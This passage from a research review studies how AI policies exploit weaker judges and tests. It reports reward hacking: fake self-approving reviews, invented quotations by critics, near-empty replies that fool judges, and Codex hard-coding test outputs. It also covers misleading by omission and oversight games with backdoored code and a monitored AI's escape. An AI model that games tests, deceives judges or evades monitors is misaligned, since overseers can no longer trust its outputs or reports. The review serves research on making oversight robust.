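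| Correct after all, or arguably so | 9 |
| Other | 2 |

The policy therefore computed the wrong thing more often than it made a single arithmetic error in an otherwise sound solution, as it did in the problem about the pictures. In one problem, Bernie buys two chocolates a week at $3 each, and the question is how much he would save in three weeks at a shop that charges $2. The policy used $3 as the price at both shops and concluded that he would save nothing. The judge accepted this answer, although the question it was given stated the $2 price.

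The policy made errors of this kind before training too. In another problem, one town has 2,000 people, a second has 500 fewer than three times as many, and a third town's population depends on the second's. Before training, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy gave two wrong answers, which the judge scored 0.15 and 0.32, and 0.32 was high enough for acceptance. At step 22 of training, the policy wrote that 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550, and the judge scored its solution 0.68.

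Arithmetic slips do not appear to be more common among the errors that weaker judges accept. They made up 10 of the 40 answers Wang examined from the runs with the smallest Qwen judge, and 9 of the 40 from those with the largest. In all 11 pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than the ones it rejected, so the policy had not simply learned to win approval by writing longer answers.

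A model that criticises answers can also mislead a judge that doesn't check its claims. In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a critic replied to the solution before the judge gave its verdict, and was rewarded if the judge rejected the solution. With the weakened judge, which could not reason before it answered, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. It used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and easily swayed the judge. The judge could have caught the invented quotations by checking them against the solution, which was part of the same text. The risk in this setup was that the judge would reject a correct answer, rather than approve a wrong one.

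### Text that should not have counted

When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy alone against its judge, the policy began to add commentary in which it played the judge, or an opponent called Bob, and approved its own solution. One such remark, made with the weakened judge, was "The judge is convinced". When the policy got the letter-typing problem wrong, it followed its total of 128 with imagined reviews, including one in which Bob could find no flaws. It also wrote that its "reasoning has to be exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)". About 90% of the policy's answers contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

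No opponent took part in these runs, but the policy's instructions said that one, Bob, would scrutinise the solution, that a judge would decide, and that the reasoning must be "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow". The commentary repeats some of this wording and reads much like planning that belonged in the policy's private reasoning. That may explain where the first examples came from, but not how the habit spread to nearly every answer. The spread suggests that the judge rewarded the commentary or something that came with it.

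The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. A judge that couldn't solve the problem had little reason to rule out a flaw, because only the policy's instructions stated that all questions were solvable. Adding that statement to the judge's instructions might have closed this loophole.

Kenton and colleagues link these habits to high rewards for wrong answers, based on a partly automated reading of the transcripts, but they don't claim to fully understand how the exploitation works in individual solutions. In the letter-typing problem, the judge's written evaluation didn't mention the imagined reviews. The reviews may have influenced the verdict anyway, or the argument alone may have been enough. Judging the same solution again without the reviews would help show whether they made a difference.

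Length can also sway a judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute these wins to the judge's bias towards long answers, and they restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words.

All these runs used a judge weaker than the policy, so they can't show that the habits would succeed without a knowledge gap. The best evidence that they would comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which the judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare the reply with it. The problem appeared when a training run collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a stock opening about solving the problem step by step, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still marked them correct.

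Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such replies on a range of judges, using questions from five collections. Some replies were only a punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. Larger models were not reliably better, as Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 13%, far fewer than Qwen2.5-72B.

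### When better information helps

A developer who finds that an overseer is approving wrong answers could give the overseer more information, such as the source passage or help from an expert. This should work against invented statistics and misused technical terms, which succeed because the overseer doesn't know enough to spot them. It would help the programming evaluators less, because they could already run the code and mainly needed more varied tests. More information about the subject would not help a judge that accepts a punctuation mark as an answer even though it has been given the correct one.

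Zhao and colleagues got better results by giving the judge less information. When they removed the question and left only the reply and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of the empty replies to GSM8K questions fell from 88% to zero. Acceptance fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

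Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

The most effective remedy was to train judges to reject empty replies. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges trained this way accepted less than 1% of the empty replies on average, and still agreed with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did. The training taught them no new mathematics. It also required the researchers to know what to look for, which was easy when a reply contained no answer but is much harder when it contains an invented statistic and the person labelling it doesn't know the subject.

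## Is a larger gap easier to exploit even without training?

Training makes a policy better at the task and also gives it practice at winning approval from one particular overseer. If it then wins more approval for wrong answers, either change could be responsible. To study the gap by itself, researchers don't train the models further, and instead vary who oversees whom, how hard the questions are, or what the overseer can see.

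### Pairing strong models with weak ones

Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games that simulate oversight. In each game, a guard tries to stop an opponent, called Houdini, from evading oversight.

- In Mafia, five villagers (the guards) talk and vote to work out which player is secretly the Mafia.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the guard is the judge.
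- In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a correct program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the guard inspects the code for tampering.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, the guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape worked.

Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one as guard and one as Houdini. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time, but these ratings measure skill at a single game. The effect of a gap in general ability depends on how much general ability improves skill at that game.

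Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to rise with its general ability only between two levels. Below the lower level, the model can't play at all, even with a little more ability, like a toddler at chess. Above the upper level, it already plays perfectly, like an adult at noughts and crosses. The researchers tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' skill ratings roughly followed the predicted pattern, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

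The slopes in the four oversight games were very different.

| Game | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Guard's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises | rises faster |
| Debate | stays flat | rises |
| Backdoor Code | rises steeply | barely rises |
| Wargames | stays mostly flat | rises |

These results fit poorly with the idea of a single knowledge gap, because the effect of widening the gap depends on which side changes. Making Houdini 100 points stronger in general ability widens the gap as much as making the guard 100 points weaker, but in three of the four games the guard's ability mattered more than Houdini's. In Debate, a stronger pair of debaters was no harder to judge, perhaps because each had to face the other, but a weaker judge did worse. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their mathematics judge, they could not tell whether the wider gap or the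 judge's lower absolute ability explained the result. The games suggest that the judge's absolute ability may have mattered more.

Backdoor Code is the exception. A backdoor counted only if the altered program still passed its original tests and failed on the chosen input, and stronger models met both conditions more often. Guards caught working backdoors from stronger models as often as those from weaker models. Houdini's rating rose because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, and they were apparently no better at hiding them.

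### Why the same gap gives different results

Engels and colleagues then ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In the simplest case, where one point of general ability brings one point of skill in both roles, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

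p(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^n

D is the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final Houdini. A is the guard's head start, the number of points by which a guard's rating exceeds that of a Houdini with the same general ability. D is 400 points in all of the following invented cases.

| Guard's head start | Success with one step | Success with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9% | 6% |
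| 200 points | 24% | 25% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |

A task that favours the overseer by 400 points cancels a 400-point gap, so the task matters as much as the gap. Splitting the gap into steps makes things worse in an even game and helps only a little in the other two cases.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes and head starts they had fitted for the real games and picked the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Its lead over the other games therefore doesn't show that it is far safer, since a random player almost never wins those.

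Nobody observed these rates, which are for a 400-point gap. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The estimates extend straight lines beyond the data and assume that the lines don't flatten there, although Engels and colleagues predict that they eventually will. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the percentages. In all four games, the estimated chance of successful oversight generally fell as the gap widened.

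### Harder questions for the same overseer

The gap can also widen when the questions get harder while the overseer stays the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. One of the easiest is that sound can travel through a vacuum, and one of the hardest is that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

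For each misconception, a model wrote a persuasive paragraph supporting it and another refuting it. The persuasive paragraph had an advantage, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared the paragraphs using the reward model used in training Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023.

The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the truthful reply 95% of the time when the truthful reply was a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right". When the truthful reply explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still won 45% of the time.

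Crowd-workers made the same choice between falsehood and explanation and could not look anything up. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 choices in all. They also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, they had no personal stake in hearing agreement. This makes the experiment a better test of missing knowledge than most experiments on sycophancy, where flattery and ignorance are hard to separate.

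The difficulty scale is weak because it is based on the probability that Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, not on what the workers knew. That probability was below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions, so about six of the eight roughly equal levels must consist of claims that Claude 2 rejected almost outright. The hardest level also includes claims that a sensible person might defend, such as that we are living through an epidemic of sleep loss, and Sharma and colleagues admit that some of their misconceptions may be true. Some of the apparent failures on hard questions may therefore be reasonable disagreements. Harder questions probably do make overseers easier to mislead, but 45% is not the error rate for any particular knowledge gap.

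They also used the reward model to choose among 4,096 responses from a model they told to argue for the misconceptions. On the hardest level, about 75% of the chosen responses failed to refute the misconception. An ideal selector, which takes a truthful response whenever there is one, would have failed on about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model passed over a truthful response.

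The instruction to deceive matters here. The reward model could give a high score to the best of many falsehoods, but when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from a model without that instruction, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured became less common.

Later research on sycophancy shows that a model's knowledge doesn't necessarily protect the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available versions of models at different stages of training. Models fresh from their initial training on text seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but all the versions trained further did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Such a model may know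 much more than its user and still agree with the user's mistake. There is less evidence about the users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how humans perceive the responses.

### Hiding the passage

Withholding a text gives the experimenter the most control over what the overseer lacks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) both used hard questions from QuALITY, which Wen's reading task also used. The questions are about science-fiction stories, so general knowledge is little help. Each question had one correct and one wrong option.

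In consultancy, a consultant who has the story argues for one option, which is correct half the time. The judge has not read the story but can ask questions, and a program marks which of the consultant's quotations come from the story. Michael's judges were people, and the consultants were either people or GPT-4. Khan's team tested both people and language models as judges, with a language model as consultant.

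| Study | Judge | Consultant | Accuracy alone, no story | Accuracy with consultant, no story | Accuracy with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | people | people | about 50% | 74% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| 2023 | people | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| 2024 | people | language model | 60% | 78% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| 2024 | language model | language model | 48% | 54% | 92.5% |

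The language model judging alone was about 44 points more accurate with the story than without it, and a consultant closed only 6 points of that gap. For people, the gap was about 29 points, and a consultant closed 18. People lacked the same kind of information as the model, so something else evidently made them harder to mislead, perhaps better questions or more suspicion.

Overall accuracy hides the number that matters most here, the false positive rate. Since the consultant defends the wrong option half the time,

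accuracy = (T + (1 − F)) / 2

where T and F are the true and false positive rates. Michael and colleagues report the two halves separately. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 fooled the judge only 13% of the time, and judges were actually less accurate when it defended the correct answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie gives the consultant away, while a judge who finds no lie may remain doubtful.

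The false positive rate tripled even though the judge was missing the same story, and the difference was the consultant's skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training in honesty may have made it an unusually poor liar. The comparison is also rough because it rests on 96 sessions with human consultants and 76 with GPT-4, and the group of participants changed during data collection.

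The human consultants could mislead judges without inventing much. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. The average session with a human consultant revealed only the 5.8% of the story that the consultant chose to show. Checking quotations stops fabrication, but a consultant can still leave out the sentence that settles the question.

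Khan and colleagues varied the consultant's skill more deliberately. They had a model write several arguments, and a second model, which had not seen the story, chose the most persuasive. Choosing from more arguments helped consultants win more often but made judges less accurate, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the correct one. Selecting arguments for approval thus made wrong answers more successful without any training or change in the information gap. When two models argued against each other, more persuasive arguments instead raised judges' accuracy.

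Access to the text is a poor measure of the gap between overseer and model. Wen's human evaluators had the passage for three minutes, yet judged only about 57% of answers correctly even before reinforcement learning. Khan's human judges never saw the story and were right 78% of the time. The two groups answered different questions, and Khan's judges could also ask questions and knew which quotations were genuine. Still, three minutes with 5,000 tokens may help an overseer less than a few short quotations they can trust.

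These results also may not apply to tasks where the overseer sees everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a benefit for judges without the source text, but they did not find it reliably in such tasks.

### When the overseer is a fixed set of tests

All the evidence so far suggests that a stronger or more persuasive model is at least as hard to oversee, and usually harder. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In this study, coding agents, which write and revise programs with little human help, built 30 systems ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The overseer was a set of automatic tests.

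The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, and can revise its program until those tests pass. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database program, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification already requires the combinations, so the hidden tests add no new demands. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by a simple difference:

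gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the exam questions that Bowman's participants also answered, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. This gap is a result, and is unrelated to the knowledge gap between policy and overseer.

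The gap is smaller for stronger models mostly because their programs have fewer faults. The visible tests were no better at catching the faults those programs did have. If every model passes nearly 100% of the visible tests, the gap is close to the share of hidden tests that the program fails, so it measures how much is wrong with the program. Similarly, when an overseer accepts every answer, approval exceeds accuracy by 1 − a.

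This also explains much of the conflict with the other experiments. In consultancy, the experimenter makes half the answers wrong however able the consultant is, and Sharma's persuasive paragraphs were written under instructions to be wrong. These designs measure how convincing errors are, but they remove the main benefit of a stronger model, which is making fewer errors. Suppose a weak model gets 60 out of 100 questions wrong and its overseer accepts 40% of those errors, or 24. If a stronger model gets 20 wrong and the overseer accepts 70% of them, that is only 14 accepted errors. A larger gap can therefore make each error more likely to be accepted and still leave fewer accepted errors in total.

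That benefit may not last if people give stronger models harder work. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), as expected when length is a crude measure of difficulty. Even so, a strong model on a long task could easily leave more undetected faults than a weak model on a short one.

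It is debatable how much of this counts as reward hacking. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate. They also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They attribute the small changes to the difficulty of the combinations. In those cases, the gap probably measures what the agent could not do and has little to do with exploiting the tests.

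The clearest exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the compiler task. It wrote a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. As with Khan's consultants, selection was enough for the exploit to win without any training.

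A fixed set of tests has one advantage over a human or AI judge, which is that a model can't persuade it. Skill at programming, however, does help a model meet the requirements that nobody tests. But tests can't become more suspicious or ask questions as a judge can, and once every model passes them, they no longer distinguish good programs from bad. A developer who saw only the visible test results could not have told which of the SpecBench models had built a working system.

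## Does the gap predict how far training exploits the overseer?

Suppose a developer trains the same policy against two judges, and the weaker judge ends up accepting more of its wrong answers. The gap could be the cause, because the policy was further ahead of the weaker judge. Or the weaker judge may be easy to fool, whoever writes the answers. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because with the policy fixed, the gap changes only when the judge does. Kenton and colleagues encountered this confound when they weakened their mathematics judge.

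If the gap determines how much exploitation occurs, an overseer that is safe today becomes unsafe as policies get stronger, but if only the overseer's quality matters, a stronger policy makes little difference. Researchers need a crossed design to separate these explanations, training several policies against several overseers so that some pairings have similar gaps but different overseers, and others have the same overseer but different gaps.

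### Twelve pairings

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Before this training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Four judges graded both policies, three graded only the smaller and one graded only the larger, for a total of 12 judge-policy pairings.

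Wang's gap, logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), measures the judge's lead over the policy. It therefore runs in the opposite direction to the knowledge gap, and a larger value should mean a safer overseer. Since logit(0.33) is −0.71 and logit(0.61) is 0.45, the gap is

logit(AUC) + 0.71 with the smaller policy, and logit(AUC) − 0.45 with the larger one.

Among pairings that share a policy, ranking the judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. For the smaller policy's seven judges, the rank correlation between AUC and how far training fooled them is −0.89, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. A researcher who had trained only this policy could report that the gap predicts exploitation very well, but the same seven results would support the same claim about the judge's AUC.

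### How far training fooled a judge

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at the start, so Wang measures how much of a judge's initial resistance disappears. For each pairing, Wang set the threshold for acceptance so that the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers before training. If F₀ is the false positive rate at that point and F is the rate later on, the fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

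The value of h is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The onset is the step at which h first reaches a set level, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive windows of five steps. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

The pairing that produced the picture sum, the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, has a gap of 1.49. The judge accepted 21.8% of wrong answers at the start and 54% in the plateau window, so h = (0.54 − 0.218) / (1 − 0.218) = 0.41. Across four runs, h reached 0.3 after an average of 45 steps.

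When the smaller policy was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, h reached 0.3 after only 17 steps, even though this judge has a bigger lead, 2.40. If the gap determined how quickly training exploits the judge, this should have taken at least as long as it did with the smaller lead. The false positive rate rose from 26.5% to 86%, which gives a plateau of 0.82.

Wang chose this comparison and one other before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter judge, and both turned out the same way. In the other comparison, the smaller policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge (gap 1.76) reached the 0.3 level after 14 steps and plateaued at 0.98, while the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge (gap 0.99) took 22 or 23 steps and plateaued at 0.65.

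The contradiction holds under most other ways of combining the policy's accuracy with the judge's AUC. This matters because the formula for the gap is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. Putting the two measures on a logit scale doesn't make them equivalent, since chance is an AUC of 0.5 but a policy that guesses at a number is almost never right. Either comparison would stop contradicting the gap explanation only if the policy's accuracy counted for less than about a third as much as the judge's AUC. Ranking the pairings by the ratio of judge size to policy size also leaves the contradiction in place.

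### The same judge with a stronger policy

The four judges that graded both policies allow a more direct test, because switching from the smaller policy to the larger one narrows the judge's lead over the policy while the judge stays the same. Each cell below lists the smaller policy's figure first.

| Judge | Gap | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.8 / 0.3 | 14 / 17 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
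| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.4 / 1.0 | 17 / 23 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.8 / 1.5 | 49 / 45 | 0.37 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1.9 / 0.4 | 19 / 34 | 0.83 / 0.80 |

With three of the four judges, the larger policy took longer to fool the judge than the smaller one did and plateaued no higher, whereas it should have fooled them sooner and more thoroughly if the gap mattered. The 7-billion-parameter judge is the exception, but the differences there are small, and correcting the answers that the automatic check misread lowers the larger policy's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37.

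The larger policy may have been slower because it could earn more of its reward by being correct. Similarly, the policy that Lyu and colleagues trained exploited its judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the same problem is harder for a weaker policy. Wang also looked at 324 problems that both policies had failed in every initial attempt. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy still reached a higher plateau on them, 0.83 against 0.66, so the result doesn't come from the two policies getting different questions wrong.

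One of Wang's results does support the gap as a predictor. The main analysis, specified in advance, used the 0.5 level. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached that level after about 90 steps, against an estimated 192 for the smaller one. Wang rejects this finding because the judge's plateau was below 0.5 with both policies, so a run could reach 0.5 only temporarily, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never did. At the 0.3 level, which Wang had also specified in advance, the difference disappears. Rejecting the finding is reasonable, but Wang did so after seeing the results.

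### Judge AUC against the gap

Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlations were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | With judge AUC | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | −0.69 [−0.94, −0.14] | −0.30 [−0.80, 0.34] |
| Steps until h reached 0.3 | 0.51 [−0.18, 0.92] | 0.15 [−0.52, 0.72] |

Judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus, and this is the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. Concluding that AUC matters and the gap doesn't would also require showing that the two correlations differ. For the plateau, the difference is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies. Wang therefore says that 12 pairings cannot formally separate the two explanations.

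They are also hard to separate because Wang measured each AUC on the answers of the policy being judged. All four shared judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, and the smallest judge's AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.677. The judge's AUC therefore already reflects part of what makes a stronger policy harder to oversee, and comparing AUC with the gap attributes that part to the judge.

A judge's size predicts the plateau within a family of models but not between families. In each of the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo-2 families, training fooled the larger judge less. But when judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters graded the same policy, which was about 15 or 16 times smaller, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The judges' AUCs correctly predict the order of these plateaus but give little indication of the size of the difference between Llama and OLMo-2, whose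 AUCs were almost equal.

Training also did more damage when the judge was weaker. After 150 steps, the smaller policy's accuracy was still 33% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter one and 2% with the smallest OLMo-2 judge. Those last two judges accepted almost every answer by then. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. Its failure to improve with the judges is therefore not evidence against them, but its fall to 9% and 2% is evidence against the two weakest.

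These judges would have looked much better to a developer who watched only the answers written during training. Those answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, and with the smaller policy and the best judge, accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. Wang found that the policy had mostly become more consistent, giving the answers it already favoured more often. During training, it chose each word at random according to its probabilities, whereas in the tests it always took the most probable word. In one pairing, 50 steps of training raised accuracy by 23 points when words were chosen at random, but by only 3.5 points when the policy took the most probable word, with an interval that includes zero. Training on the correct answers had the same effect early on, so the rise is not a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

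### What the design leaves out

Almost all of Wang's judges were at least as strong as the policy, but the concern is weaker overseers. Wang added the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to cover this case. It was much smaller than the policy it marked but solved the problems almost as well. It resisted for 18 steps and plateaued at 0.98, compared with 17 steps and 0.97 for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge marking the same policy. A plateau of 0.97 leaves almost no room for a weaker judge to do worse, so this comparison provides little evidence on whether the gap predicts exploitation.

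The gap could therefore have an effect at ability levels Wang didn't test. Engels and colleagues expect ability to affect oversight only within a certain range. Two policies that solve 33% and 61% of school math problems may both be too weak to exploit a judge in any way that takes skill.

Wang's evidence is also thin. Each pairing had two to four runs, all on one set of problems with one prompt. Wang recorded only two of the eight judges' own ability to solve the problems, and so had to use AUC to measure a judge's skill. Wang wrote a plan for each stage before running it, but added the gap formula, the plateau comparisons of the two chosen pairs and the 12-pairing correlations after the main results were in.

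An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics, and drafted the paper. Wang proposed the questions, designed the stages, and checked the results. The AI's role is no reason to dismiss the findings, and the paper reports its failed checks and changes of plan in unusual detail. But only one person checked the AI's work, so an independent repetition would be more useful here than it usually is.

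### Forecasting exploitation before training starts

A developer would like to know before training whether a judge will resist exploitation. On the first eight pairings, Wang tested eight new measures that need no training run, such as how the judge reacts to a correct solution with its last step corrupted. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which is how steeply the chance of an answer being correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

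Wang then froze the formula and tested it on three judges that had not been used to choose it. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. Predictions of the plateau were off by an average of 0.19 using the slope and 0.10 using AUC. With eight candidates and only eight pairings, one candidate was likely to fit well by luck. AUC's perfect score is also weak evidence, because a random ordering of three judges is right one time in six.

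Zhou proposes a simpler forecast, the risk score:

risk = F × (1 − a)

F is the judge's false positive rate and a is the policy's accuracy, both before training. F(1 − a) is therefore the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted at the start. In the main experiment this is about 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51.

A stronger policy makes fewer errors, which lowers its risk score, but the gap explanation implies that it is more dangerous. Both could be right, because the score is meant to predict how far approval will exceed accuracy, whereas the gap explanation is about how easily each error gets past the overseer.

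Zhou claims that the score ranks settings by how badly they turn out. Some of that success is built in, because the score already makes up most of the difference between approval and accuracy before training begins. And it does not hold for the four Qwen3 models that judged their own answers:

| Parameters of policy and judge | Risk score before training | Approval minus accuracy after training |
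|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 4 billion | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 billion | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk score but the second-worst outcome. As a judge, it was at first the strictest of the four, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but after training it accepted 93%, though the judge itself had not changed. Strictness at the start seems to have helped the Llama model that accepted only 13% of its own errors, so perhaps strictness has to be extreme to last. No score of this kind can explain why Zhou's five Gemma runs had different outcomes, because they all began with identical figures.

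Wang's data don't settle whether the risk score or AUC is the better forecast. On the first eight pairings, the risk score ranked the plateaus more accurately, with a correlation of 0.88 against 0.76 for AUC. For the seven judges of the smaller policy, Wang's figures give correlations of 0.61 for the risk score and 0.89 for AUC.

### The size of the reward model

The idea that the overseer's quality matters more than the policy's strength predates the work on AI judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, then optimised a policy against each one.

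As training moved the policy away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the score followed

R = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the distance the policy has moved (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β × d. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, so the differences came down to β. In an invented case with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the policy could train against them for longer and gain more before its true score declined.

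Gao's team also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount, although the team had expected the larger policy to exploit it substantially faster. This held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. In this small crossed design, much as in Wang's results, changing the overseer mattered far more than changing the policy. The policies were also far larger than the 12-million-parameter overseer, a situation missing from Wang's pairings. But the experiment included only two policy sizes, and it used another model's judgments as the truth.

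Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did a similar experiment with story writing. Their judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, compared two stories and picked the better one. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of Reddit stories with readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

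Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, moving up to judges with 8 and 14 billion still brought improvements when the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning. So there was no sign that matching the policy's size makes an overseer good enough. Wang says an earlier version of this paper, which ICLR 2026 rejected, found that the judge's size mattered most. The new version makes a weaker claim. Raychev and colleagues did not train every policy against every judge, and when they varied the judge with the policy fixed, this also changed the gap.

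Their results also suggest that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor predictor of how well it will judge the outputs of a policy trained to win its approval. Judges trained to reason before giving a verdict agreed with the reference on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, but the policies trained against the reasoning judges were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one case, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60% to 83%. The policy trained against the improved judge reached a much higher peak rating, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained against the original judge.

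This contradicts Wang's finding about AUC less directly than it may seem to. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers, which are closer to what the judge will face in training. None of Wang's judges reasoned before the verdict, so Wang's results don't include the comparison that surprised Raychev's team. Stories also have no correct answer, so the false positive rate is undefined for them, and a low rating may only mean that two judges differ in taste.

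### Sums that the overseer could have redone

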